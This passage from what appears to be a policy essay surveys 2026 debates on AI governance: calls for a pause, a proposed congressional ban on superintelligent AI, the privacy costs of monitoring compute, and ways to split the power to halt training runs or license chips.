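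Others think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the United States might manage to slow down alone without losing its lead. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic rule would not provide enough time.

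Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI and systems that have certain "precursor" traits. One practical advantage of a ban over a licensing system is that officials don't have to judge whether a company's safety argument is good enough, though they would still have to decide which systems the ban covers. The magazine Reason argues that the list of traits would criminalize AI that people already use. A narrower list would reduce that problem but might take effect too late.

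Enforcing any of these rules would require information about who is using chips and for what. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs, of which there are far fewer. A registry of large clusters and a check on very large runs would affect few companies. A system that inspected every computation would let its operator see medical research, journalism and private conversations, even if nobody built it for that purpose.

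A power to block also concentrates control in whoever holds it. Critics already worry about this within companies. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces a statement in which scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders accuse Anthropic of consolidating power while it races to build self-improving AI. Moving the final decision to a government reduces the company's power but lets the government punish a company it dislikes. The vague grounds for the June order show why that worries people.

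Splitting the power would reduce this risk. A law could require any order to stop a training run to have published reasons, an expiry date and quick court review, so that an agency acting alone could stop a run for a few weeks but not indefinitely. For chip licenses, five countries, for example, could each hold part of the signing key, with any three able to issue a license. No single country could then stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, or quietly license its own, but three countries acting together could still do either.
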